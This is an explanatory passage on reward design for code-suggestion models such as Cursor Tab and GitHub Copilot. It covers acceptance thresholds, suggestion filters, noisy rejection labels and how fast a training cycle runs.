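Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the probability of acceptance is above 25 percent. More generally, if the reward is *A* for an acceptance and −*B* for a rejection, the threshold is *B*/(*A* + *B*). Rewards of +1 and −1 would make the threshold 50 percent.

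If rejections carry no penalty, the threshold falls to zero and the model should show every suggestion that has any chance of acceptance. Positive-only training has the same flaw. Nobody presses Tab to accept an empty suggestion, so the training data would never include a case in which the model showed nothing.

A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and filter its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite an analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot used a small separate model to score suggestions and hid those that scored below 15 percent. Their best guess is that the score predicted whether the user would accept the suggestion. Training such a filter would also require examples of rejected suggestions.

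Cursor reports that its new model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), which would mean the model mainly dropped suggestions that users did not want. The actual reward also depended on the length of suggestions and other factors, and Cursor gives no comparison with a model trained only on acceptances.

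The reason for a rejection matters less here than in the picture game. The suggestion may have been wrong, or the programmer may not have decided what to write next. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain point out that even a model with perfect knowledge could not predict the next edit in some situations. In either case, showing nothing would have been better, so the developer does not need to know which it was.

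Some recorded rejections are accidental, however. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source system that records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. It therefore records a rejection when someone spends eleven seconds reading a good suggestion. If the system recorded 10 percent of all acceptances as rejections, a threshold of 25 percent would in effect become 27.8 percent, and the model would be slightly too cautious. If most of those errors involved long suggestions, the model could learn to avoid long suggestions even when they were useful.

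Cursor also has more and fresher data than most developers. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Penalties do the most damage when the model has already become unlikely to produce the penalized response, and this short cycle leaves little time for that to happen. For the coding model Composer, Jackson and colleagues complete a cycle in about five hours. They report that the training signal is noisy even with fresh data, and that they need large batches to make progress.
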